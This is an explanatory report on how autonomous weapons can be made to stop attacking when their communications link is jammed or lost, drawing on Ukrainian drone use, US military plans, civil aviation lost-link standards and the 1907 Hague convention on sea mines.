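# Control-loss triggers and performance-based triggers for disengaging autonomous weapons when communications are disrupted

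## What is a disengagement trigger, and what does a weapon do when one trips?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had a few such weapons since the early 1980s, including ship-defense guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some now want aircraft that can do similar work over a battlefield. These weapons can go wrong with nobody at the controls, so designers may build in a safeguard that makes them stop. Disengagement means that the weapon stops or abandons an attack, by itself or on command. A trigger is the condition that causes disengagement, and the fallback action is what the weapon does next, such as holding fire or flying home.

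Designers can use either or both of two kinds of trigger. A control-loss trigger trips when human operators can no longer supervise or command the weapon, which in practice means they have lost the communications link through which they watch, command or stop it. A performance-based trigger trips when measurements suggest that the weapon is working outside its tested limits or making too many errors, whether or not operators can still reach it. The choice matters most when an enemy is trying to cut the link. If the enemy succeeds, a weapon with only a control-loss trigger stops attacking, which is one reason armed forces dislike that design. With only a performance-based trigger, the weapon may go on attacking when nobody can call it off.

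### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Much of the debate borrows its terms from a US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

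With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human operator selects the individual target or the specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave Schneider the example of a radar-homing missile. A pilot concludes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches. After some distance the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody can supervise the missile after launch or call it back, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. A weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if no human can communicate with it after launch.

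An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive treats such weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when too many missiles or aircraft are coming in for a human to track.

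Other autonomous weapons need no supervision. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into), can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours without an operator stepping in. The radar-homing missile also attacks radars, but its pilot had a particular radar in mind, while the Harpy's operators choose an area and a type of target. The directive makes the same distinction, so a particular formation of tanks can count as a specific target group but a model of tank cannot.

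### How a link degrades

In an invented example, an uncrewed aircraft with two small missiles patrols a box of countryside for 30 minutes at 30 metres a second, covering 54 kilometres. Its commander has authorised it to find and attack armoured vehicles inside the box, and operators watch its video from a ground station 9 kilometres from the middle of the box. The bounds on time, area, target type and number of attacks are pre-set limits, which humans fix before launch and which stay in force even if the aircraft loses its link to the ground station. Ten minutes into the patrol, the link fails, with 20 minutes and 36 kilometres left to fly.

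The aircraft's link has one channel that carries commands up and another that carries video and status reports down. If only the downward channel fails, the operators can't see what the aircraft is doing but can still order it to stop. If only the upward channel fails, they can watch an attack but can't stop it.

Distance weakens a radio signal, and terrain or the curve of the Earth can block it. An aircraft flying at 100 metres drops below the horizon of a ground-level antenna about 36 kilometres away. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for civilian pilots, also lists interference and equipment failure as causes of a lost link. Delay is a problem even when the link works. A signal relayed by a high-orbit communications satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, so a stop order arrives at least half a second after the event that prompted it. In that time the patrol aircraft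 flies 15 metres. If video processing stretches the delay to two seconds, it flies 60 metres.

An enemy can also attack the link. Jamming disrupts it with interference, which may block it completely or stop only the video while short commands still get through. Spoofing sends the weapon false signals that it accepts as genuine, so it may miscalculate its position or register a healthy link when it is no longer connected to its own operators. Jamming therefore tends to trip a control-loss trigger, while spoofing can prevent one from tripping. Ukrainian units have tried replacing radio with fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which radio jamming does not affect, though Horowitz pointed out in the Schneider interview that somebody can cut the cable.

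Finally, operators may shut the link down themselves. Radio transmissions can give away a unit's position, so a commander may order silence for an hour. A receiver on the aircraft that only counts missing messages would register the same thing as under jamming, even though nothing has failed.

### What the safeguard measures, and when it trips

An automatic safeguard needs a measurement, a rule for deciding from it when to stop, and a fallback action. The measurement and the rule together make up the trigger.

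Civil aviation offers the plainest working examples. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the US standards body RTCA has published guidance, DO-400, for uncrewed aircraft whose link is unavailable or drops out for an unacceptably long time. The measurement is the length of the interruption, and the rule is a time limit. *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to air traffic controllers, explains that operators program the fallback action, called the lost-link procedure, into the aircraft's flight management system and tie it to the flight plan. The aircraft may also show transponder code 7400 so that controllers know it has lost its link.

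A control-loss trigger for a patrol aircraft could depend on a short message that the ground station sends every second. The trigger would trip when ten messages in a row fail to arrive, during which time the aircraft flies 300 metres. For a performance-based trigger, onboard software might compare the camera's images with those engineers used to test the target-recognition system. The trigger would trip when the resemblance stays below a set minimum. Either trigger could lead to the same fallback action.

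Any trigger can err in two ways. In a spurious trip, the trigger trips although continuing would have been acceptable. In a failure to trip, it does not trip although the weapon should have stopped. On the invented patrol the errors might look like this:

| | Spurious trip | Failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| Control-loss trigger | A hill blocks the link for 15 seconds, and the aircraft abandons a sound attack on a tank. | Messages still arrive every second, but the operators' video has frozen and they cannot see what the aircraft is attacking. |
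| Performance-based trigger | Haze pushes the images below the floor, though the software would still have recognised the tank correctly. | The software classes a farm tractor as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, and every measurement is normal. |

Deciding what counts as an error requires people to set a standard of acceptable risk. In the Department of Defense's directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, not reducing risk to the lowest level possible. The department expressly rules out achieving safety by never engaging. A trigger that trips on every patrol would therefore fall short of this standard, even if no civilian were ever harmed.

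### The fallback actions and what each one needs

The mildest response is to hold fire, which means the aircraft flies on but releases no weapons. For this to be safe, the block on weapon release has to work independently of whatever has broken, and designers have to decide what happens to a missile already in the air. Holding fire is also safe only if doing nothing is harmless, which is mostly true for the patrol aircraft but false for a Phalanx gun when missiles are seconds away from the ship. A drone that carries its own warhead cannot hold fire indefinitely, because its fuel runs out and the warhead comes down with it.

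A second option is to attack only preselected targets, which an operator chose before the link failed. In effect, this makes an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Some Ukrainian drones come close to this. Horowitz told Schneider that if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, the drone can still reach and hit the target. At 30 metres a second, the last kilometre takes 33 seconds, so the pilot's decision is still recent. Horowitz added that such a drone may carry a library of permitted targets. If it used the library to find a new target after losing the link, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon, and the fallback would have given it more freedom to attack.

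An operator's selection of a target becomes less reliable as time passes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. A tank moving at 10 metres a second can be 12 kilometres away after 20 minutes, and other tanks may have driven into the place it left. This fallback action therefore needs a way to re-identify the same target, an expiry time on the operator's choice, and some check that civilians have not moved in beside the target.

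Loitering means circling while waiting for the link to return. The aircraft needs fuel, a reliable position fix and airspace where it endangers nobody. It also needs a time limit, since the link may never return.

The limit depends on what the aircraft does next, which is usually to fly home. In the invented case, the ground station is also the landing site and is five minutes from the middle of the box, so the aircraft must stop circling while it still has more than five minutes of fuel. Under the US air traffic rules in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a lost-link plan should include at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and preplanned points at which to end the flight if the aircraft can't be recovered. An armed aircraft also needs people at the other end who expect it, including friendly air-defence crews, who cannot ask its operators what it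 is doing. A safety briefing published by the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) lists an unsafe return to base among the hazards of unmanned systems. Satellite navigation is another weak point. TacLink C2, a drone software vendor, warns that an aircraft with poor GPS reception may be unable to work out where "home" is, and the jamming that cuts a link may well come with interference to navigation.

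The remaining two actions are permanent. A weapon self-neutralises by making itself harmless without exploding, for instance by disabling its fuze. It self-destructs by blowing itself up, which also keeps it out of enemy hands. Some landmines already do one or the other after a set time. Self-neutralisation has to work even after a crash, and anyone who finds the weapon still has to treat it as live, because they may not be able to tell from the outside that it is safe. Self-destruction needs a place where blast and debris will hurt nobody. Civil aviation chooses termination points in advance for this reason, but an aircraft that has lost its position cannot find them, and people may have moved into the area since.

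A weapon can also take several of these actions in order. The patrol aircraft could hold fire at once, loiter for five minutes, turn for home and, if it could not get there, come down at a chosen spot. Safety engineers have found it harder to write rules for the later steps. Another set of NDIA slides, on gaps in US safety guidance, lists the case in which an autonomous system's first response fails to fix the problem.

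### Losing the link and losing control

The NDIA briefing lists loss of communications and loss of control as separate hazards, and either can occur without the other. An aircraft may do exactly what its commander intended after losing its link, or misbehave faster than any operator can react while the link is working perfectly. But people who write about these weapons disagree about what control is.

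Horowitz argues that humans can exercise control in advance. In one example, a commander authorises an air-to-air attack in a place without communications, and an operator launches a missile that finds its target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz holds that accountable humans have still made the decision, just as they do with today's AIM-120 air-to-air missile. Horowitz also objects that the phrase "in the loop" implies continuous human oversight, which even existing weapons lack. On this view, the patrol aircraft remains under control after minute ten as long as it stays within its pre-set limits.

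Others hold that control requires the ability to intervene while the weapon is operating. Some legal scholars argue that a human must remain available as a last safeguard against mistakes that the machine cannot recognise. They accept limits on area and time as a substitute only if the limits are tight enough that each attack can still be traced to a person's decision. On this view, people lose control of the patrol aircraft when the communications link fails.

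Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) take a position between the two in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They argue that human control needs a combination of limits on the weapon itself, control over the environment (for example, keeping civilians out of the area), and supervision with the power to intervene. Losing the link removes only the supervision. How serious that is depends on how much control the other two measures provide. The difficulty, as the study describes it, is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will strike, when or where.

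Much of the disagreement is about how far a situation can change between launch and attack. Suppose that at minute 18 a line of farm tractors enters the patrol box and the software mistakes them for armoured vehicles. They are inside the area, within the time limit and classified as a permitted target type, so the pre-set limits allow the attack. An operator with a working link might have stopped it, though a tired one watching poor video might not. On a five-minute patrol over open sea that commanders know to be empty of civilian ships, the two views would give nearly the same answer.

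## Why do armed forces want weapons that keep working without a link?

An enemy can defeat a weapon that has a control-loss trigger just by jamming its link. Armed forces also have other reasons for wanting weapons that keep working without a link. Some of these require only a weapon that can finish an attack a human has begun, while others require one that can find its own targets.

### What a weapon gains by doing without a link

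In 2025 Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones that a Ukrainian pilot sent against warehouses in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Another crew then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator agreed on a target building, and the pilot switched the drone to its onboard software. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). If losing the signal had aborted the attack, the third attempt would have failed too.

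Letting a drone steer itself on the final approach works because the crew chooses the target before the drone reaches the jamming. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, Kateryna Bondar found that Russian portable jammers protect a few hundred metres around a valuable target. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that takes over from the pilot for the final approach. Early versions could take over 400 metres from the target, and by the summer of 2025 the module could do so from 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 2,000 metres in two minutes.

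Working without a link also hides the crew, because steering signals could give away their position. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week, though radio emissions may not explain all of those losses. The link can also reveal the weapon. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. One of them recalled that troops could pick up the video from an approaching analogue drone and see what it was heading for.

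Weapons that keep working without a link can also save manpower. A pilot who steers by video can fly only one drone at a time, so if each attack takes 20 minutes, the pilot can make three an hour. If the pilot only has to launch each drone and assign it a task, at two minutes apiece, that rises to 30. This would help Ukraine, whose front-line units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, according to The Cipher Brief. But a human would spend less time on each attack. Ukraine's Avengers software, which picks out enemy equipment in video for people to check, can flag up to 12,000 items a week, or 71 an hour, day and night. The Cipher Brief article questions whether exhausted analysts can do more than rubber-stamp them. For now, having one operator command many attack drones is mostly a plan, and Bondar found only small-scale experiments with swarms.

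On some missions, a weapon has a poor link even if nobody jams it. Radio hardly penetrates seawater. The Ukrainian drones that attack Russian oil refineries can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, and they must also cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border. According to CSIS, they follow routes of more than 1,000 preset points and find their position by comparing what their sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data.

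Armed forces also want to avoid the delay that a link adds. Bondar describes a lag of two to three seconds in the signals of piloted drones, during which a vehicle at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 to 67 metres. Software on the drone can track the vehicle without that lag. Air defence needs speed even more, and Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a human approving each shot. Speed is a good reason to let a weapon fire without waiting for approval, but a poor reason to give up the ability to stop it. In a talk to a UN weapons meeting, published by the think tank CNAS (2015), Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire automatically, and pointed out that their operators can physically disable a system that ignores a stop command.

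Scharre added a motive that has little to do with performance. Countries may build autonomous weapons because they are afraid that others will.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Published figures rarely separate drones that lost their link from drones that failed for other reasons. Front-line operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap piloted drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15%. The CSIS study lists four causes of failure: the difficulty of flying the drones, terrain that blocks the signal, moving targets, and jamming, some of which comes from Ukraine's own side.

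In late 2024, the share of Russian Shahed-type attack drones lost to electronic warfare rose to 45% over two months, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. These drones mostly fly to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation, so the figure mainly measures lost navigation, not lost contact with an operator.

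The table compares hit rates with and without onboard guidance. The Bumblebee figure comes from a sales pamphlet summarised by DroneXL (2026). The last three rows cover the HX-2, an attack drone that its German maker, Helsing, advertises as highly autonomous under jamming. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* reports the front-line result, which comes from a Ukrainian document obtained by the German outlet Welt. Razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reports the exercise result.

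| Drone | Hit rate | Sample and date | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap piloted drones | 10–15%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No count; study of March 2025 | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Drones with onboard guidance for the final approach | 70–80% | No count; same study | Ukrainian military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
| Bumblebee, with onboard guidance | Over 70% | No count; 2025 | Manufacturer, in DroneXL |
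| HX-2 at the front | 36% | 5 of 14; reported early 2026 | Ukrainian document, in Militarnyi |
| HX-2 in an exercise in Lithuania | 88% | 15 of 17; 2026 | razomua.media |
| HX-2 in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% | No count; reported early 2026 | Manufacturer, in Militarnyi |

CSIS concludes that onboard guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That holds if 20% of unguided strikes succeed, which is the top of CSIS's range. If only 10% succeed, the gain would be seven- or eightfold, and compared with strikes by highly skilled pilots it would be less than threefold. CSIS also reports that crews need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is roughly the same estimate in another form, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means 1.3.

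The 70 to 80% hit rate calls for caution. Some of the people who vouched for it work for companies that sell the technology, and none of them gave a count. A hit also means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may damage a tank without destroying it. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. If better crews received the guidance first, or used it on easier targets, the comparison would overstate the software's effect. A captain who integrates new technology into Ukraine's Khartia brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be true, because most pilots are not highly skilled. In that case, guidance mainly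 improves the results of less skilled pilots.

The HX-2 numbers are real counts, but small ones. With 14 attempts, the true hit rate at the front could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 65%, compared with 64 to 99% for the exercise. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but people disagree about its cause. Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cuts the drones' links to their operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Welt attributes the gap to unstable video, limited ability to pick up targets and awkward touch controls. Helsing rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions, and later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the drone still depended on its link despite its onboard guidance, perhaps because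 an operator has to find the target on video before the software can take over.

Guided drones were also a small part of the war until recently. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, and Ukrainian companies produced 4.5 million of the small piloted kind that year, by Molloy's figures. NORDA's modules equal about 1% of that output, although it is only one supplier. Range grew in 2026. The Hornet, a US-designed drone that costs $6,000 and flies more than 100 kilometres, attacks Russian convoys while partly piloted by AI, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. President Zelensky announced in May that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres, but this is an official total for all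 drones, so the software's contribution is unclear.

In most of these cases a human picked the target and the software completed the attack, so the drone was a semi-autonomous weapon. The Ukrainian figures are therefore evidence for a fallback action that lets a weapon finish an attack on a preselected target, but much weaker evidence for one that lets it search for targets itself. Some drones have begun to do such searches. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert said that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, and the drone then searches by itself if contact fails. The expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

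### American plans for the Pacific

Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the US military was preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which made autonomous weapons "increasingly critical". In September 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American formations must expect to be "jammed across the spectrum", according to Harper's *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (2026). He cited Ukraine's use of drones with onboard guidance as an example of how to respond, according to MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*.

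Two weeks later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In October, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will set up a component of it. The team building the command calls its one-year effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat armoured French troops. In a memo of 30 November, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, said they want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to propose a commander to the president by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from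 Congress.

The project is mainly about quantity and cost. The approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win the "cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on defence than the attack costs. Using cheap drones in large numbers does favour having fewer operators per weapon, but nothing in that mission requires a weapon to attack after losing its link. In an October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that commanders in the Pacific and in Europe may need different mixes of systems, and that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which ones to expand. The way evaluators score these systems will affect safeguards, because a weapon that correctly breaks off an attack will look like a failure if they count only hits and costs.

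The most explicit official statement is in the Joint Staff's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reporters who read it quoted the passage in a June story, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passage is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a forecast and does not authorise such systems. It cites speed and competition, two of the three reasons Scharre gave in 2015, but the quoted sentence does not mention the third, lost communications. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the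 loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Some evidence of the revision is public. The U.S. Air Force announced in its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) that it had aligned its targeting doctrine with the joint publication, JP 3-60, including 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm.

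### How much the alternatives cover

Scharre argued in 2015 that losing communications does not by itself create a need for autonomous weapons. An uncrewed aircraft with no link can still strike fixed targets that humans approved in advance, much as a cruise missile does. If an aircraft finds an unexpected target, a human can approve the attack over a link with about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Scharre thought autonomous weapons might be desirable in two other cases, when hunting mobile targets with no communications at all and when an uncrewed vehicle must defend itself while nobody can reach it.

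Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil supports the point about fixed targets. Between January and May 2026 its long-range drones hit at least 15 refineries and left nearly 40% of Russia's primary refining capacity offline, according to Molloy. A refinery does not move, so planners can choose it weeks ahead. The main obstacle to such attacks is air defence. Only 5 to 9% of Ukrainian strike weapons get through, according to an Associated Press account summarised by the Ukrainian site Censor.NET (*Only 5-9% of Ukraine’s long-range strikes penetrate Russian air defences*). Letting the weapons choose their own targets would not have prevented the rest from being shot down.

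Better navigation can also restore accuracy without letting the weapon choose its target. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* presents an analysis by journalists, which found that Russian glide bombs became more accurate after Russia fitted more jam-resistant satellite receivers. In one sector in 2025, the bombs struck the tree lines where Ukrainian troops shelter 1.3 times as often as random bombing would have. In another sector in 2026, the ratio was about 3.5. The two sectors may differ in other ways, so the receivers may not explain all of the improvement.

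Neither method helps much when the target drives away. Scharre's slow link works better in that case. At 56 kilobits a second, a compressed still picture of 70 kilobytes takes ten seconds to send, and the reply can be a single word. That is fast enough for attacking a parked missile launcher, and often a tank, but too slow for stopping a missile coming at a ship. The weapon also has to transmit the picture, which breaks radio silence, and someone has to be free to look at it.

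Engineers can also make the radio link harder to jam. In 2024, seven jammers at a Ukrainian test range failed to defeat the V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from the American company Shield AI, according to CSIS. Ukrainian forces then flew one 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a mobile air-defence missile battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. They found a mobile target in a jammed area without an autonomous weapon, though this was a demonstration with the company's engineers on hand. Molloy's interviewees say crews and jammer operators have kept adapting to each other since.

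Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, gives off no signal for an enemy to detect, and works in basements and tunnels where radio fails. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and cites later reports of 40 to 50, with Russia reportedly aiming for 65. The spool is heavy and reduces the payload. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly slowly to keep their cables from snagging, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Each drone also still needs a pilot, so cable doesn't help an army that is short of pilots. Jamming would rarely trip a control-loss trigger on such a drone, but a snagged or cut cable could.

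For most attacks near a front line, a cable or a lock-on from outside the jamming gives commanders much of what they want while a human still picks the target. Attacks on distant fixed targets need good navigation and a decision before launch. The remaining missions are against moving targets beyond the reach of a cable, such as warships at sea, submarines, and missile launchers that hide and relocate, when there is no usable link or forces have orders to stay silent. These missions are fewer than the general case for autonomous weapons implies, but they matter a great deal in the Pacific war that American planners describe. In that war, the last human decision could be hours old when the weapon attacks. NORDA's drones act on a decision about two minutes old, so hit rates from Ukraine are a poor guide to how well such a weapon would choose targets.

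## How does a control-loss trigger work?

The operator's equipment sends the weapon a regular signal, and the weapon stops attacking if the signal is missing for too long. Some trains use the same idea, and their brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a pedal.

### From the last signal to the fallback action

The ground station sends the patrol aircraft a message, called a heartbeat, once a second. Each heartbeat carries the time it was sent and a code that only someone with the station's secret key can produce, so the aircraft can reject messages from senders without the key and old messages that arrive late. A genuine, recent heartbeat restarts a timer on the aircraft. If the timer reaches its limit, called the time-out, the trigger trips and the aircraft begins its fallback action. The timer has to be on the aircraft because nobody can send a stop order once the link is lost. The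 FAA's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), written by a committee of industry and government experts, assumes the same design, with an onboard timer that counts down from the last successful communication.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, gives the most exact official wording in *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), its standards for civil aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground. In the nominal state, the link is good enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely. An interruption puts the aircraft into a "decision state". If the link recovers within a set "decision time" (the time-out), the aircraft returns to nominal. Otherwise, it enters the lost-link state. The pilot may also declare the link lost.

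ICAO counts a link as interrupted when it goes silent, and also when it is intermittent, too slow or prone to corrupting data. The aircraft can detect delay by ignoring any message more than, say, two seconds old. A failure of the downward channel is harder to detect, because the aircraft may keep receiving messages while its own video is not getting through. To address this, the ground station can include in each heartbeat the number of the last status report it received. If that number stops rising, the aircraft stops restarting its timer. The trigger then covers both directions, as it should under the FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), which treats the failure of either channel as a lost link.

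### Who may restore the weapon

Under ICAO's standards, an aircraft in the decision state can return to normal by itself, but once it has entered the lost-link state, only an action by the remote pilot can bring it back. If the pilot's action were not required, an aircraft at the edge of radio range would keep switching in and out of its fallback action. The equipment must indicate to both the pilot and the aircraft that the link has returned, and the aircraft must be able to confirm at any time that an authorised station is controlling it.

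The rule matters more for an armed aircraft. Suppose the patrol aircraft loses its link at minute 10 and regains it at minute 16. In those six minutes the operators see nothing, the aircraft flies 10.8 kilometres, and a tank moving at 10 metres a second could travel 3.6 kilometres. When the link returns, the video should come back, but weapon release should stay blocked until an operator has checked where the aircraft is and what is in view, and has authorised attacks again. On a civil flight the remote pilot is the obvious person to make the checks, but the person flying a military aircraft may have no authority to approve an attack, so the designers would have to use separate codes for permission to fly and permission to attack.

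### The 1907 rule on drifting mines

The oldest precedent is a treaty on sea mines, the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, usually called Hague Convention VIII, which was signed on 18 October 1907 and entered into force on 26 January 1910. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines had drifted out to sea and sunk merchant and fishing vessels. The governments at The Hague would not give up mines, so they agreed on what must happen when a user loses control of one.

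Article 1 of the 1907 Hague Convention VIII bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". On paper, this is a control-loss trigger in which the condition is the end of human control, the time-out is an hour and the fallback action is self-neutralisation. The only missing part is a signal. A drifting mine of 1907 received nothing from the ship that laid it, so it could not detect that control had ended, and the treaty does not define control. The simplest way to comply was a clock that started when the mine entered the water and never restarted. Such a mine would go dead after an hour even if the ship was still alongside. In a two-knot current, it would drift 3.7 kilometres in that time.

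Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, with no hour's delay allowed. A mechanical switch on the cable can detect the break. Under Article 3, if anchored mines cease to be under surveillance, the side that laid them must warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

The rule for torpedoes depends instead on the result of the attack. Article 1 bans torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark. The crew of a 1907 torpedo boat lost control of a torpedo at launch, yet the treaty lets it run on, fully armed, towards its target. This is probably because somebody had aimed the torpedo at a particular ship, whereas a drifting mine sinks whatever ship comes along. The United States distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in much the same way. Torpedoes of that period could not detect a miss,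 however, so their makers needed a substitute condition, such as reaching the end of the run.

*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, partly because it was binding only if every country in the war was a party. *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists Argentina and Chile as having signed but not ratified, and China as joining only in 1917. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which explode without contact when they sense a ship nearby. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments could agree to such a rule, though it provides little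 evidence of how well the rule worked.

### Lost-link procedures for uncrewed aircraft

Modern aviation specifies the fallback action in more detail than the trigger. The FAA's committee wanted the action above all to be predictable, because a controller has to keep other aircraft away from one that nobody can redirect. Under the 2016 notice, a controller who sees the lost-link code looks up the procedure for that flight, clears the way for it and reports the event. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller handles it under the rules for emergencies. The notice was temporary, but the FAA moved its text into the standing order for controllers in 2017, according to the agency's record of *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reports that Britain has since adopted the same code, though ICAO had not yet recognised it.

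The committee also suggested that operators put the ground station's phone number in the flight plan. If the link fails, the pilot can then tell an air traffic controller by phone what the aircraft is going to do. A call would also help friendly air-defence crews who see an armed drone returning without a link, provided the enemy has not cut the phone lines.

Another proposal was for special holding points where an aircraft can circle after losing its link. In live flights between 2012 and 2015, the Pentagon and the FAA found such points useful and fairly easy to manage, but only a few aircraft took part. When FAA researchers later talked controllers through more crowded cases, they saw possible problems near airports, where several aircraft might need to hold at once. The problem could be worse for military drones, because jamming could send a whole group to the same holding points in the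 same minute, while a civil aircraft usually loses its link alone.

An aircraft that has lost its link keeps acting on its own. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative*, a paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers, explains that the collision-avoidance system stays on, so the aircraft may swerve away from a fighter that comes to inspect it. ICAO's drone panel has therefore drafted changes to warn interceptors. Designers of an armed aircraft need to specify which functions stop when the link is lost and which continue. Target selection and weapon release should stop, while navigation and collision avoidance must continue.

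Official procedures barely cover the weapons. DASA, Australia's military aviation safety regulator, notes that NATO's airworthiness standard for drones covers neither the release of weapons nor deliberate interference with the link. But the US Department of Defense set a narrow rule in 2012 that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets when communications degrade or fail.

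Even the civil standards are not settled. ICAO adopted its link standards in 2021 with a start date of 26 November 2026, but Diotalevi (2024), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative*, reported that ICAO had postponed its drone standards to November 2028. By April 2026 its technical commission had recommended November 2030 for the companion rules on flight operations, and its drone panel was still working out how good a link has to be. ICAO lets the decision time vary with the airspace. The FAA's committee thought it could be much longer in high-altitude cruise than near an airport.

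### How long should the time-out be?

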